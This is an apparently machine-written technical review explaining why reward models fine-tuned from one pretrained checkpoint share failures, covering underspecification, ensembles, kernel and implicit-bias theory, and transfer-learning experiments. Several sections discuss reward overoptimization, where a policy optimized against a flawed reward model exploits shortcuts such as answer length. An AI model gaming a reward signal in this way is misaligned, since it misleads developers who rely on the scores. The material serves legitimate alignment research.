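# Why reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint fail in the same ways

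## Reward models, shared checkpoints and underspecification

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect, when they train a chatbot or pick the best of several answers it has written. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a language model after pretraining on a large body of text.

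Suppose a team fine-tunes several reward models from one checkpoint on the same preference data and changes only the seed, which determines the few random choices made during fine-tuning. The models do about equally well on held-out preference pairs. They disagree on some answers unlike those in the data, which suggests that the random choices have considerable influence there. But they are all wrong in the same direction on other unfamiliar answers, and independent random choices should rarely cause that.

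Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fine-tuned 25 reward models per task and model size, five from each of five checkpoints that differed only in pretraining seed. At 770 million parameters, the models that judged summaries picked the one people had preferred in 69.3% of held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across the 25. Their scores diverged when the summaries were written by a language model trained for high reward. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had earlier tested whether disagreement among reward models fine-tuned from a single checkpoint predicted their error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never rose above 0.36, so agreement among the models was poor evidence that they were right.

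### How a reward model is built

Gleave and Irving describe the common way to build a reward model. Developers copy the weights of the pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which turned the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, with a linear layer that has random weights and outputs one number. They then train the whole network on preference data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives much the same design as the default, with a small linear layer that takes the network's hidden state at the end of the answer as input.

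Before training starts, two reward models from one checkpoint are therefore identical up to the final layer, so they represent the same features of an answer. They differ in the random weights of that layer and, once training begins, in the order of the training pairs. Lambert adds that developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Such a short run also gives the pretrained layers little time to change.

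Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training lowers the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

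loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers get equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The formula does not include the reason for the preference, so rewarding any property that separates preferred from rejected answers in the training pairs will lower the loss, even if that property is unrelated to quality.

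### Why optimisation leaves the training data behind

Developers use the finished reward model to score answers that nobody has labelled. In best-of-n selection, they draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Each answer is an ordinary sample from the language model, but the one they keep has an unusually high score. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. A single draw has a 0.1% chance of producing such an answer, but a thousand draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and best-of-n selection will tend to pick it.

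The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved the answers. It compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly with n because the search stays near the original language model.

Reinforcement learning goes further. It changes the weights of the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and each update starts from where the last one ended. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for distance and maximise

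average r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model, original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without the penalty the divergence rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can therefore reach answers that the original model would practically never have written. Often there is a gap even before optimisation begins, because the labelled answers came from some other model. The dialogue preferences that Eisenstein and colleagues used compare answers from a model with 52 billion parameters, whereas the answers they wanted to score came from a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

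Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers the gold score.

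Adding preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By their analysis, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Even with more data, reward models will still have to score answers that their training pairs were uninformative about.

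### Underspecification

The standard account of what happens on such inputs comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those predictors behave differently on other data, testing them on the held-out data can't show which ones will do well there.

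The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit the counts equally well but can forecast peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure finds depends on its starting value of D, and when they drew the starting values from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too. Starting values from a narrow range would presumably give forecasts that agree closely, even though very different forecasts would fit the case counts equally well. Reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint may similarly agree because they share a starting point.

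D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification in large networks by training the same model several times and changing only something arbitrary, typically the random seed. They confirm that the copies perform almost identically on ordinary held-out data. Then they measure how much the copies vary on a stress test, a set of inputs that probes behaviour the ordinary data does not cover. If the copies vary widely and their accuracy on the ordinary data does not predict the variation, training did not determine that behaviour.

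One of these experiments has the same design as fine-tuning a group of reward models from one checkpoint. The researchers fine-tuned a single pretrained image network 30 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varying the fine-tuning seed and how they initialised the new weights. Accuracy on held-out ImageNet images was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. They then stress-tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. On average, two runs disagreed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 9.4% of the ImageNet images from the same classes.

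The runs also shared failures. The average run labelled only 52% of the ObjectNet images correctly, but two runs gave the same label to about 75%, so any two runs, on average, gave the same wrong label to at least 22% of the images. Like reward models, these runs from one checkpoint disagreed on some of the test set and made the same mistakes on other parts of it.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which the training data tie a misleading feature so closely to the label that the best-scoring predictor has to use it. Their example is a classifier of skin lesions trained on photographs in which doctors had marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink. Structural failure should give two identically trained predictors the same defects, so variation between runs is the sign of underspecification. But underspecification can also produce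 shared failures when all runs start from the same checkpoint. The data may allow several equally good predictors, and every run may still arrive at one with the same defects. Comparing fine-tuning seeds would then show no variation. The researchers describe their method as conservative because a handful of seeds does not explore all the equally good predictors.

They also have evidence that the pretrained checkpoint matters. They pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied much more, with its correlation with real employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Runs from the same pretrained copy tended to rely on stereotypes to a similar degree.

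The underspecification that matters here concerns how reward models rank answers, but the scores themselves are also underdetermined. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x changes neither the loss nor the ranking. This is harmless unless someone combines scores from different models. Suppose one model gives answers A and B the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. If each answer gets the lower of its two scores, B wins by 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its ranking, but A now wins by 3 to 1. Eisenstein and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a small extra penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

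### Common error and run-specific error

When reward models disagree, a natural response is to combine several of them into an ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble share a checkpoint and differ in fine-tuning seed, while the members of a pretrain ensemble come from checkpoints with different pretraining seeds. The combined score may be the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the scores of answers on which the members disagree. Because pretraining several checkpoints is expensive, the members of many ensembles share even more than those of a finetune ensemble. For example, *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions ensembles that put several output layers on a single network.

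How much an ensemble can achieve depends on what its members have in common. Let eⱼ be the error of run j on some answer, its score minus the score the answer deserves. Hold the checkpoint and the preference data fixed, and let c be the average error over all possible fine-tuning seeds. Whatever is left over, uⱼ, is peculiar to run j. For an ensemble of J runs:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

(1/J) Σ eⱼ = c + (1/J) Σ uⱼ

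The run-specific errors are independent across seeds and average zero, so the last term has variance Var(u)/J and shrinks as the ensemble grows. The common error c does not change. Suppose the common error is one point and the run-specific error has a standard deviation of one point. Averaging five runs reduces that standard deviation to 0.45 points and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.1, but the common error is still one point.

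Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what this means for disagreement as a warning sign. Assuming the two parts of the error vary independently, the ensemble's error has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J across the answers to one prompt, while the expected disagreement among members is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J. The second expression does not include the common error, c. No other statistic can recover c from the scores alone, because raising an answer's assumed quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Recovering it requires outside evidence about quality. The only harmless part of c is the part that is equal for all answers to a prompt, since it cannot change which answer wins.

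Starting every reward model from one checkpoint is a plausible explanation for the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found between an ensemble's disagreement and its error, and they suspected it themselves. They first trained a reward model on all their human comparisons of summaries and treated it as an oracle. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions, so that they knew the right probability for every pair. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, which still accounts for only about 13% of the variance in error. Bias in the human raters cannot explain the errors, because the oracle's labels were correct by definition. An unlucky sample of comparisons could still explain at least some of them, although in most of the ensembles each member trained on its own random half of the data.

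The failures these reward models share could come from the checkpoint or from the preference data. The checkpoint gives every run the same features and may make some of them much easier to use than others. A bias in the preference labels will affect every model trained on them. Gleave and Irving recount an early case in which a summarisation model learned to copy the opening sentences of articles, apparently because raters short of time had preferred copied text as a quick way to ensure accuracy. The two sources can also act together. If longer answers are usually better in the training pairs, the data may not determine whether a reward model should score length or quality, and a checkpoint in which length is easy to read out may lead every run to score length.

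To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change the checkpoint while keeping the data fixed, as Eisenstein and colleagues did by crossing pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds, or change the data while keeping the checkpoint fixed. More fine-tuning seeds will not separate them, because all the models in a finetune ensemble share the same checkpoint and data.

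## Theory of how the checkpoint settles what preference data leave open

A reward model whose features stay fixed during fine-tuning is simple enough to solve by hand. Even in this case, runs from one checkpoint can disagree on some answers and make the same mistake on others. Real fine-tuning also changes the features, which makes the mathematics harder and, under some conditions, weakens the checkpoint's influence.

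### A trained head on fixed features

Freeze the pretrained network and train only the new linear layer, or head, which multiplies each numerical feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Because the loss depends only on differences in score, let x stand for a pair of answers and φ(x) for the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The difference in score is then

f(x) = w · φ(x)

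where w is the list of head weights. If f(x) is positive, the reward model ranks the first answer higher. In the training pairs x₁, …, x_N, the preferred answer comes first.

Squared loss is easier to solve than the Bradley-Terry loss, so start there. Give each training pair a target margin yᵢ by which the preferred answer should win, and minimise ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

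w ← w − η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ)

Every update is a weighted sum of the training differences φ(xᵢ), so the head never moves in a direction orthogonal to all of them. If the two answers in each training pair have the same value of some feature, the weight on that feature keeps its random starting value.

When there are more features than independent training differences, infinitely many heads fit all the margins. Suppose gradient descent starts at w₀ and converges to a fitting head w∞, and let w′ be any other fitting head. Both give the same margin on every training pair, so w′ − w∞ is at right angles to every φ(xᵢ). But w∞ − w₀ is a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ), so it is at right angles to w′ − w∞. By Pythagoras,

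‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖²

The head that gradient descent converges to, w∞, is therefore closer to the starting point than any other head that fits the data.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove this for every loss that is lowest at a single finite output value. Their proof also covers training on random subsets of the data, so the order of the training pairs doesn't affect where a converged run ends. In this model, the fine-tuning seed therefore affects the result only through the initial head. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that this effect can be large, because a suitable starting point can lead gradient descent to any solution that fits the training data.

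The endpoint also has an explicit formula. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) writes each step of gradient descent as the starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. Choosing the sum that fits every margin gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the output of the untrained head, X is the set of training pairs and y is the list of their target margins. The kernel K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) measures how similar two pairs are in the features of the checkpoint. K(x, X) lists the similarities between the new pair and each training pair, and K(X, X) tabulates the similarities among the training pairs. Training thus corrects the untrained head's output on a new pair according to its errors on similar training pairs.

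All runs from one checkpoint share K, X and y and differ only in f₀. Rearranging the formula separates the two parts:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X) ]

The term before the brackets is the same in every run, while the bracketed term depends on the head's random starting weights. If those weights average zero over seeds, the shared term accounts for the common error and the bracketed term for the run-specific error. If the shared term ranks a pair wrongly by a wide enough margin, nearly every run will rank it wrongly.

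### A worked example

Suppose a checkpoint represents three features of an answer: its quality, its length, and a third that never varies in the training pairs, such as whether the answer contains code. In every training pair, the preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one. The checkpoint represents length at twice the scale of quality, so the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's are always (1, 2, 0). The target margin between their rewards is 1.

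One run starts with the head (0.1, 0, 0.3), which gives the preferred answer a margin of 0.1, 0.9 below the target of 1. The difference (1, 2, 0) has a squared length of 5, so gradient descent adds 0.9/5 = 0.18 times that difference and ends at (0.28, 0.36, 0.3). Another run starts at (−0.1, 0, −0.3), where the margin is −0.1, 1.1 below the target, and ends at (0.12, 0.44, −0.3). Both final heads fit the training data exactly.

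| Pair | Feature difference | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Longer, worse answer against a shorter, better one | (−1, 2, 0) | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Answers that differ only in the third feature | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Both runs wrongly rank the longer, worse answer higher, but they rank answers that differ only in the third feature in opposite orders. In the first case, the shared term is 0.6, and the run-specific terms of −0.16 and +0.16 are too small to reverse this ranking. In the second, the shared term is zero, so the random start alone determines the ranking.

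How many runs share the mistake depends on the scale of the head's random starting weights. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the run-specific term for the longer, worse answer has a standard deviation of about 1.79s. About one run in 2,500 would rank the pair correctly with s = 0.1, compared with about 37% of runs with s = 1. When s is small, nearly every run makes the mistake because what training adds to the head outweighs its starting weights.

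Suppose a second checkpoint represents quality at scale 2 and length at scale 1. The same training answers now differ by (2, 1, 0), and the longer, worse answer differs from its rival by (−2, 1, 0). A head that starts at zero ends at (0.4, 0.2, 0) and correctly scores the longer, worse answer 0.6 below its rival. On the first checkpoint, a head that starts at zero ends at (0.2, 0.4, 0) and scores that answer 0.6 above its rival. The heads differ only because the checkpoints represent quality and length at different scales, since both checkpoints contain the same information about them and the training pairs are the same.

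Scale has such a strong effect because a feature with larger values produces a larger gradient, so its weight grows more, and the head then multiplies that larger weight by the feature's larger value. Length accounts for four fifths of the training margin on the first checkpoint and one fifth on the second.

Different training pairs could also prevent the mistake. If the first checkpoint's data also included pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one, with difference (1, −2, 0) and margin 1, the only quality and length weights that fit both kinds of pair would be 1 and 0. Every run would then score the longer, worse answer −1, whatever its starting weights. The shared failure in this example therefore requires both a checkpoint that represents length at a large scale and training data in which length and quality always go together. The runs would still differ on the third feature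 with the extra pairs.

### Logistic loss, weight decay and short runs

The Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss, and with noisy labels it can lead to the same endpoint as squared loss. Suppose raters choose the better, longer answer in 73% of comparisons. The average loss is then lowest at a margin of 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Each gradient is still a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so each head ends where it did under squared loss.

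If the raters always choose the same answer, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best. Gunasekar and colleagues describe an earlier result showing that, in this case, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches the one that separates preferred from rejected answers by the widest gap for a given length of w. That direction does not depend on the starting head. In the example it is (1, 2, 0), so both runs favour the longer, worse answer by a growing margin. The weights on the third feature remain at 0.3 and −0.3, so the runs still disagree about answers that differ only in that feature, although the disagreement becomes small relative to their other scores.

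Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that the data never affect. With a penalty of ½μ‖w‖² added to the squared loss, every run in the example eventually reaches the same head, (1, 2, 0)/(5 + μ). For μ = 1, that head still gives the longer, worse answer a score of 0.5. If training ran long enough, weight decay would remove the disagreement between runs that a developer might have taken as a warning, but most of the shared failure would remain. Decay towards the starting weights instead of towards zero would preserve the disagreement.

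These results assume that training converges, but developers usually make only one pass through the preference data. The difference matters because a head trained on a frozen checkpoint may have fewer weights than there are training pairs. A head on RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, takes 768 features as input, whereas Gao and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 labelled pairs. With that many pairs, there would probably be only one best head, so all converged runs would agree.

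Short training runs can still produce reward models that disagree. If the table K(X, X) has an eigenvalue κ for some combination of training pairs, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks the error on that combination in proportion to e^(−κt), where t is training time. Suppose the example has an additional pair that differs only in the third feature, by 0.01. By the time training has removed 99% of the error on the (1, 2, 0) pair, it has removed less than 0.01% of the error on the additional pair. The head therefore quickly fits features that vary a lot in the data, but it can leave the weight on a feature that varies little almost at its random starting value.

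### When fine-tuning changes the whole network

Developers normally train the whole network along with the head. The same formula can still describe the result if training changes the network only slightly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out two conditions. Each training step must change the output by about as much as a linear approximation predicts, and the gradient of the output with respect to the weights must stay close to its value before fine-tuning. Each weight in the network then acts like a weight in a linear head, and the gradient acts as its feature. The formula holds approximately with

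K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

where θ₀ is the full set of starting weights. This is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

Malladi and colleagues prove that both conditions hold in a sufficiently wide network if the network nearly solves the task before fine-tuning begins. They illustrate this with a three-layer linear network. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One training step changes the output by a term proportional to χ, which the kernel captures, plus a term proportional to χ², which arises because two layers change at once. If the network already gives nearly the right output, χ is small and the χ² term is negligible.

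To get close to this situation in practice, they turned each task into filling in a blank. For a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the pretrained model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". This method needs no new output layer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random samples of examples for each.

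The kernel counted as solving a task if its predictions reached at least 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. It consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks by this standard. On film reviews with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel 89.2%. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel 77.8%.

The researchers also tested the two conditions directly, because good predictions alone do not show that fine-tuning works the way the kernel does. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel could change by at most a set amount. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand. Eight tasks consistently met all the criteria, but some others met only one condition. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel stayed within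 the limit, but with 64 examples per class its predictions were 65.5% accurate, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning.

A new random reward head does not satisfy the theorem's condition, and Malladi and colleagues note that no task with a randomly initialised head can. When two answers have equal scores, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is −½. Widening the pretrained network does not bring this derivative closer to zero, because the new head hasn't yet learned anything about preferences. Failing the condition doesn't prove that a reward model's features move substantially, since the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

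Their experiments suggest that the approximation does get worse with a new classification layer. With 64 examples per class on customer reviews, the kernel was 0.6 points less accurate than fine-tuning when they used the fill-in-the-blank prompt and 10.1 points less accurate when they used a new layer. The researchers first trained the new layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, so it started closer to a solution than the random head of an ordinary reward model does.

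The evidence for the premise is weak even with prompts. The researchers tested whether χ falls in a wider model by comparing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large. χ fell from 0.32 to 0.25 on one set of film reviews but rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on detecting duplicate questions. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

A random head also means that the runs no longer share exactly the same kernel. The score is v · h(x), where v is the new head and h(x) is the output of the pretrained network. The gradient with respect to v is h(x), which is the same in every run. The gradient with respect to the inner weights depends on v, and therefore on the seed. Its contribution to the kernel grows with the square of the size of v, so runs with small random heads begin with nearly the same kernel. Once the head grows, the inner weights start to move as well, and the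 kernels may diverge.

The choice of optimiser also changes the kernel. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Malladi and colleagues use the fact that early in training Adam behaves roughly like sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. In the worked example, sign descent moves a head that starts at zero along (1, 1, 0) rather than (1, 2, 0), and the head ends at (⅓, ⅓, 0). The longer, worse answer then scores 0.33 instead of 0.6, so the mistake is smaller but still there.

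They also prove that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains only small additions to the weight matrices, leaves the kernel almost unchanged when ordinary gradient descent satisfies the two conditions, so switching to LoRA probably would not remove a shared failure in that case.

### A penalty that depends on pretraining

When features change a lot, gradient descent no longer ends at the nearest linear head, but which fitting solution it reaches may still be predictable. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) covers a class of models whose coefficients are functions of other trainable numbers. In that class, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ends at the fitting solution that minimizes a penalty. The penalty depends on the starting point and on how the coefficients are computed from the trainable numbers, but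 not on the dataset.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple case. If each coefficient is the square of a trainable number that starts close to zero, gradient flow finds the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of coefficients. With fixed features and a head started at zero, it instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For the first checkpoint in the worked example, minimizing the sum of coefficients puts all the weight on length, because length achieves the margin with the smaller coefficient. The result is (0, 0.5, 0), which scores the longer, worse answer at 1 instead of 0.6, so letting features grow can make a shared failure worse.

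*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the penalty for a model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. The model is a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own hidden weight and output weight, and their product is the feature's coefficient. The network has a positive and a negative copy of each weight, so that coefficients can start at zero and take either sign. The hidden weight corresponds to how strongly the checkpoint represents the feature, and the output weight corresponds to the head.

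They train this network on one task until it fits perfectly. They then keep the hidden weights, adding together those of the two copies, set every output weight to a constant γ, and train on a second task. Theorem 4.1 in their paper states that fine-tuning ends at the coefficients β that fit the new data with the smallest total penalty Σ q(β_d; k_d), where

q(z; k) = (√k / 4) · [ 1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k) ]

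√k_d = 2c(1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²

Here b_d is the coefficient that feature d had at the end of pretraining. The constant c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and λ, between −1 and 1, measures the balance between the layers, with positive values meaning larger hidden weights. (The derivation in the paper's appendix implies 2γ² rather than γ², which does not affect the conclusions here.)

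Pretraining affects the penalty through b_d, and a feature with a large pretrained coefficient has a large k_d. When a coefficient z is small relative to √k_d, the penalty is about z²/(2√k_d), so it is smaller for features with a larger k_d. When z is large relative to √k_d, the penalty grows almost in proportion to |z|, which favours solutions that use few features.

This example uses c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, which are values from the researchers' plots, and assumes that pretraining gave length a coefficient of 1 and quality a coefficient of 0. Then √k is about 2.0 for length and 0.004 for quality, so a new coefficient of 1 has a penalty of about 0.23 on length and 2.95 on quality. Fine-tuning on one pair in which the preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer, with a margin of 1, gives coefficients proportional to √k, about 0.998 for length and 0.002 for quality. An answer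 that is one unit longer and one unit worse than another therefore scores almost a full point higher.

If the new output weights are much larger, with γ = 10, the γ² term dominates √k for both features. Both coefficients are then about 0.5, and the longer, worse answer scores almost the same as the shorter, better one. What the network learned in pretraining hardly affects the scores, even though the network still contains it.

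Anguita and colleagues distinguish four fine-tuning regimes. In the two "lazy" regimes, fine-tuning barely changes the features. In the two "rich" regimes, it changes them substantially and tends to concentrate on a few.

| Regime | Settings that lead to it | Penalty on new coefficients | Influence of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | c near 0, λ near 1 | Close to Σ β_d²/\|b_d\| | Strong |
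| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate values | Between a sum of squares and a sum of absolute values | Partial |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Close to Σ \|β_d\| | None in the limit |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | c or γ very large | Close to Σ β_d² | None in the limit |

Pretraining can stop mattering in two ways. When c or γ is very large, all features start at nearly the same strength, so the differences created by pretraining are negligible. When λ is close to −1, the output weights were much larger than the hidden weights before pretraining. Gradient flow preserves the difference between their squares, so the pretrained network relies mostly on its output layer. Fine-tuning discards that layer and starts from small hidden weights, and the new data determine which of them grow most.

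A network cannot combine the strongest possible dependence on pretraining with the strongest possible preference for few features. Anguita and colleagues measure how the penalty changes when a coefficient rises by 1%. For a new coefficient, the penalty rises by between 1%, for a sum of absolute values, and 2%, for a sum of squares. For the pretrained coefficient, it changes by between −1% and 0%. They prove that these two percentages always add up to at least 1%, so full dependence on pretraining, at −1%, requires a penalty like a sum of squares. In the intermediate regime, fine-tuning can still favour inherited features and narrow them down to a few. For a reward model, that could mean relying heavily on one inherited shortcut.

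The theory does not model the fine-tuning seed, however. Every new output weight equals γ, the initial output is zero, and gradient flow has no random data order. All runs from one checkpoint therefore end with the same coefficients, so the theorem can explain the failures these reward models share but not the differences between them.

The researchers tested the predicted effects of initialisation on larger networks. They pretrained ResNet-18, an image network, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though further reductions did not always improve it more. Larger initial weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final layer's weights before fine-tuning helped when the number of training examples was moderate.

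They also compared the last block's features before and after fine-tuning. In the settings that the theory associates with the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, the features used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of these aligned with dimensions from pretraining. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly selected from what was already there. Related evidence came from a small Transformer pretrained on arithmetic with three moduli. New moduli were noticeably harder for it to learn when they shared no prime factor with the original three.

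### Limits of these models

None of these works studies reward models. The kernel formula shows how a checkpoint could make every run prefer length, but finding out whether a real checkpoint does this would require measuring its kernel. The worked example assumes that length has the larger scale. Experiments on extractability, or how easily a feature can be read out of a checkpoint, are relevant to that assumption.

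A linear head on fixed features also differs from a large network because its loss is convex. All the heads that fit the data form one flat, connected set, and gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. Two runs of a large network can end in different loss basins, with a region of high loss on the straight line between them. The nearest-solution result doesn't predict which basin a run will reach.

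The diagonal network allows features to grow, but only those that already exist as separate inputs. It cannot, for example, combine length with topic to build a feature that detects padding. Anguita and colleagues' accuracy formulas also assume independent random inputs, whereas length, detail and quality tend to be correlated in written answers. A Transformer can form new combinations of features during fine-tuning, so preference data may influence it more than they influence the diagonal network.

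The theory may also describe longer training less well. Malladi and colleagues used at most 512 examples per class and caution that their results for Adam apply only to the early stage of training. A reward model may train on tens of thousands of pairs, which gives its features more opportunity to change. The amount of change probably also depends on the learning rate and the size of the new head, so reward models from the same checkpoint could follow the kernel formula closely under one training recipe and poorly under another.

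In the fixed-feature model, changing the pretraining seed while holding the preference data constant changes the shared failures only to the extent that it changes the kernel K. Two checkpoints with different seeds but the same architecture and pretraining text might have similar kernels. If reward models fine-tuned from both checkpoints then made the same mistake, the cause might be the preference data or a feature that both checkpoints had learned to represent in the same way.

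## Experiments with many fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint

To measure how much the checkpoint determines the result of fine-tuning a large network, researchers fine-tune the same checkpoint repeatedly on the same data with different seeds, then compare the resulting weights, features and answers. Most of the detailed experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used image and text classifiers that are small by current standards. Like reward models, these classifiers usually start as a pretrained network with a new, random output layer.

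### Image classifiers that share a basin

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started from a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it to diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays and to sort photographs, clip art and quick drawings into 345 classes. Each training set had 50,000 images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

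To test whether two finished networks lie in the same loss basin, they evaluated networks on the straight line between them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, for λ between 0 and 1

where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises along the line, a barrier separates the networks. The line has to be straight because earlier work had shown that some curved path of low loss connects almost any two trained networks. A barrier is the normal result, since averaging the weights of two good networks usually doesn't give a good network.

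They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than both. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. Sharing a starting point is therefore not enough to keep two runs in the same basin, and something about the pretrained weights must do it. The fine-tuning data mattered less, since networks fine-tuned on photographs, clip art and drawings also had no barriers between them. The basin therefore appears to come from the checkpoint.

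The weights also stayed close together. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network ended 157 units from the checkpoint. Two runs that each moved that far in unrelated directions would end about 222 units apart, so these runs probably moved partly in the same direction.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks' features using centred kernel alignment, a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays, two fine-tuned networks were most similar in the first block of layers (0.82) and least similar in the last (0.16). For networks trained from scratch, the similarity never exceeded 0.05.

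Sharing a checkpoint affected the networks' mistakes much less than their features. Two fine-tuned networks both misclassified 3,165 clip-art images, about 84% of each network's mistakes. Two networks trained from scratch shared about 87% of theirs, and a fine-tuned network shared 86% of its mistakes with a network trained from scratch. Chance overlap is higher for the networks trained from scratch, because they got about 42% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the fine-tuned networks. Two networks can also both be wrong without choosing the same class. Still, most of these shared failures did not require a shared checkpoint. Ambiguous images, wrong labels or the common training data could have caused them.

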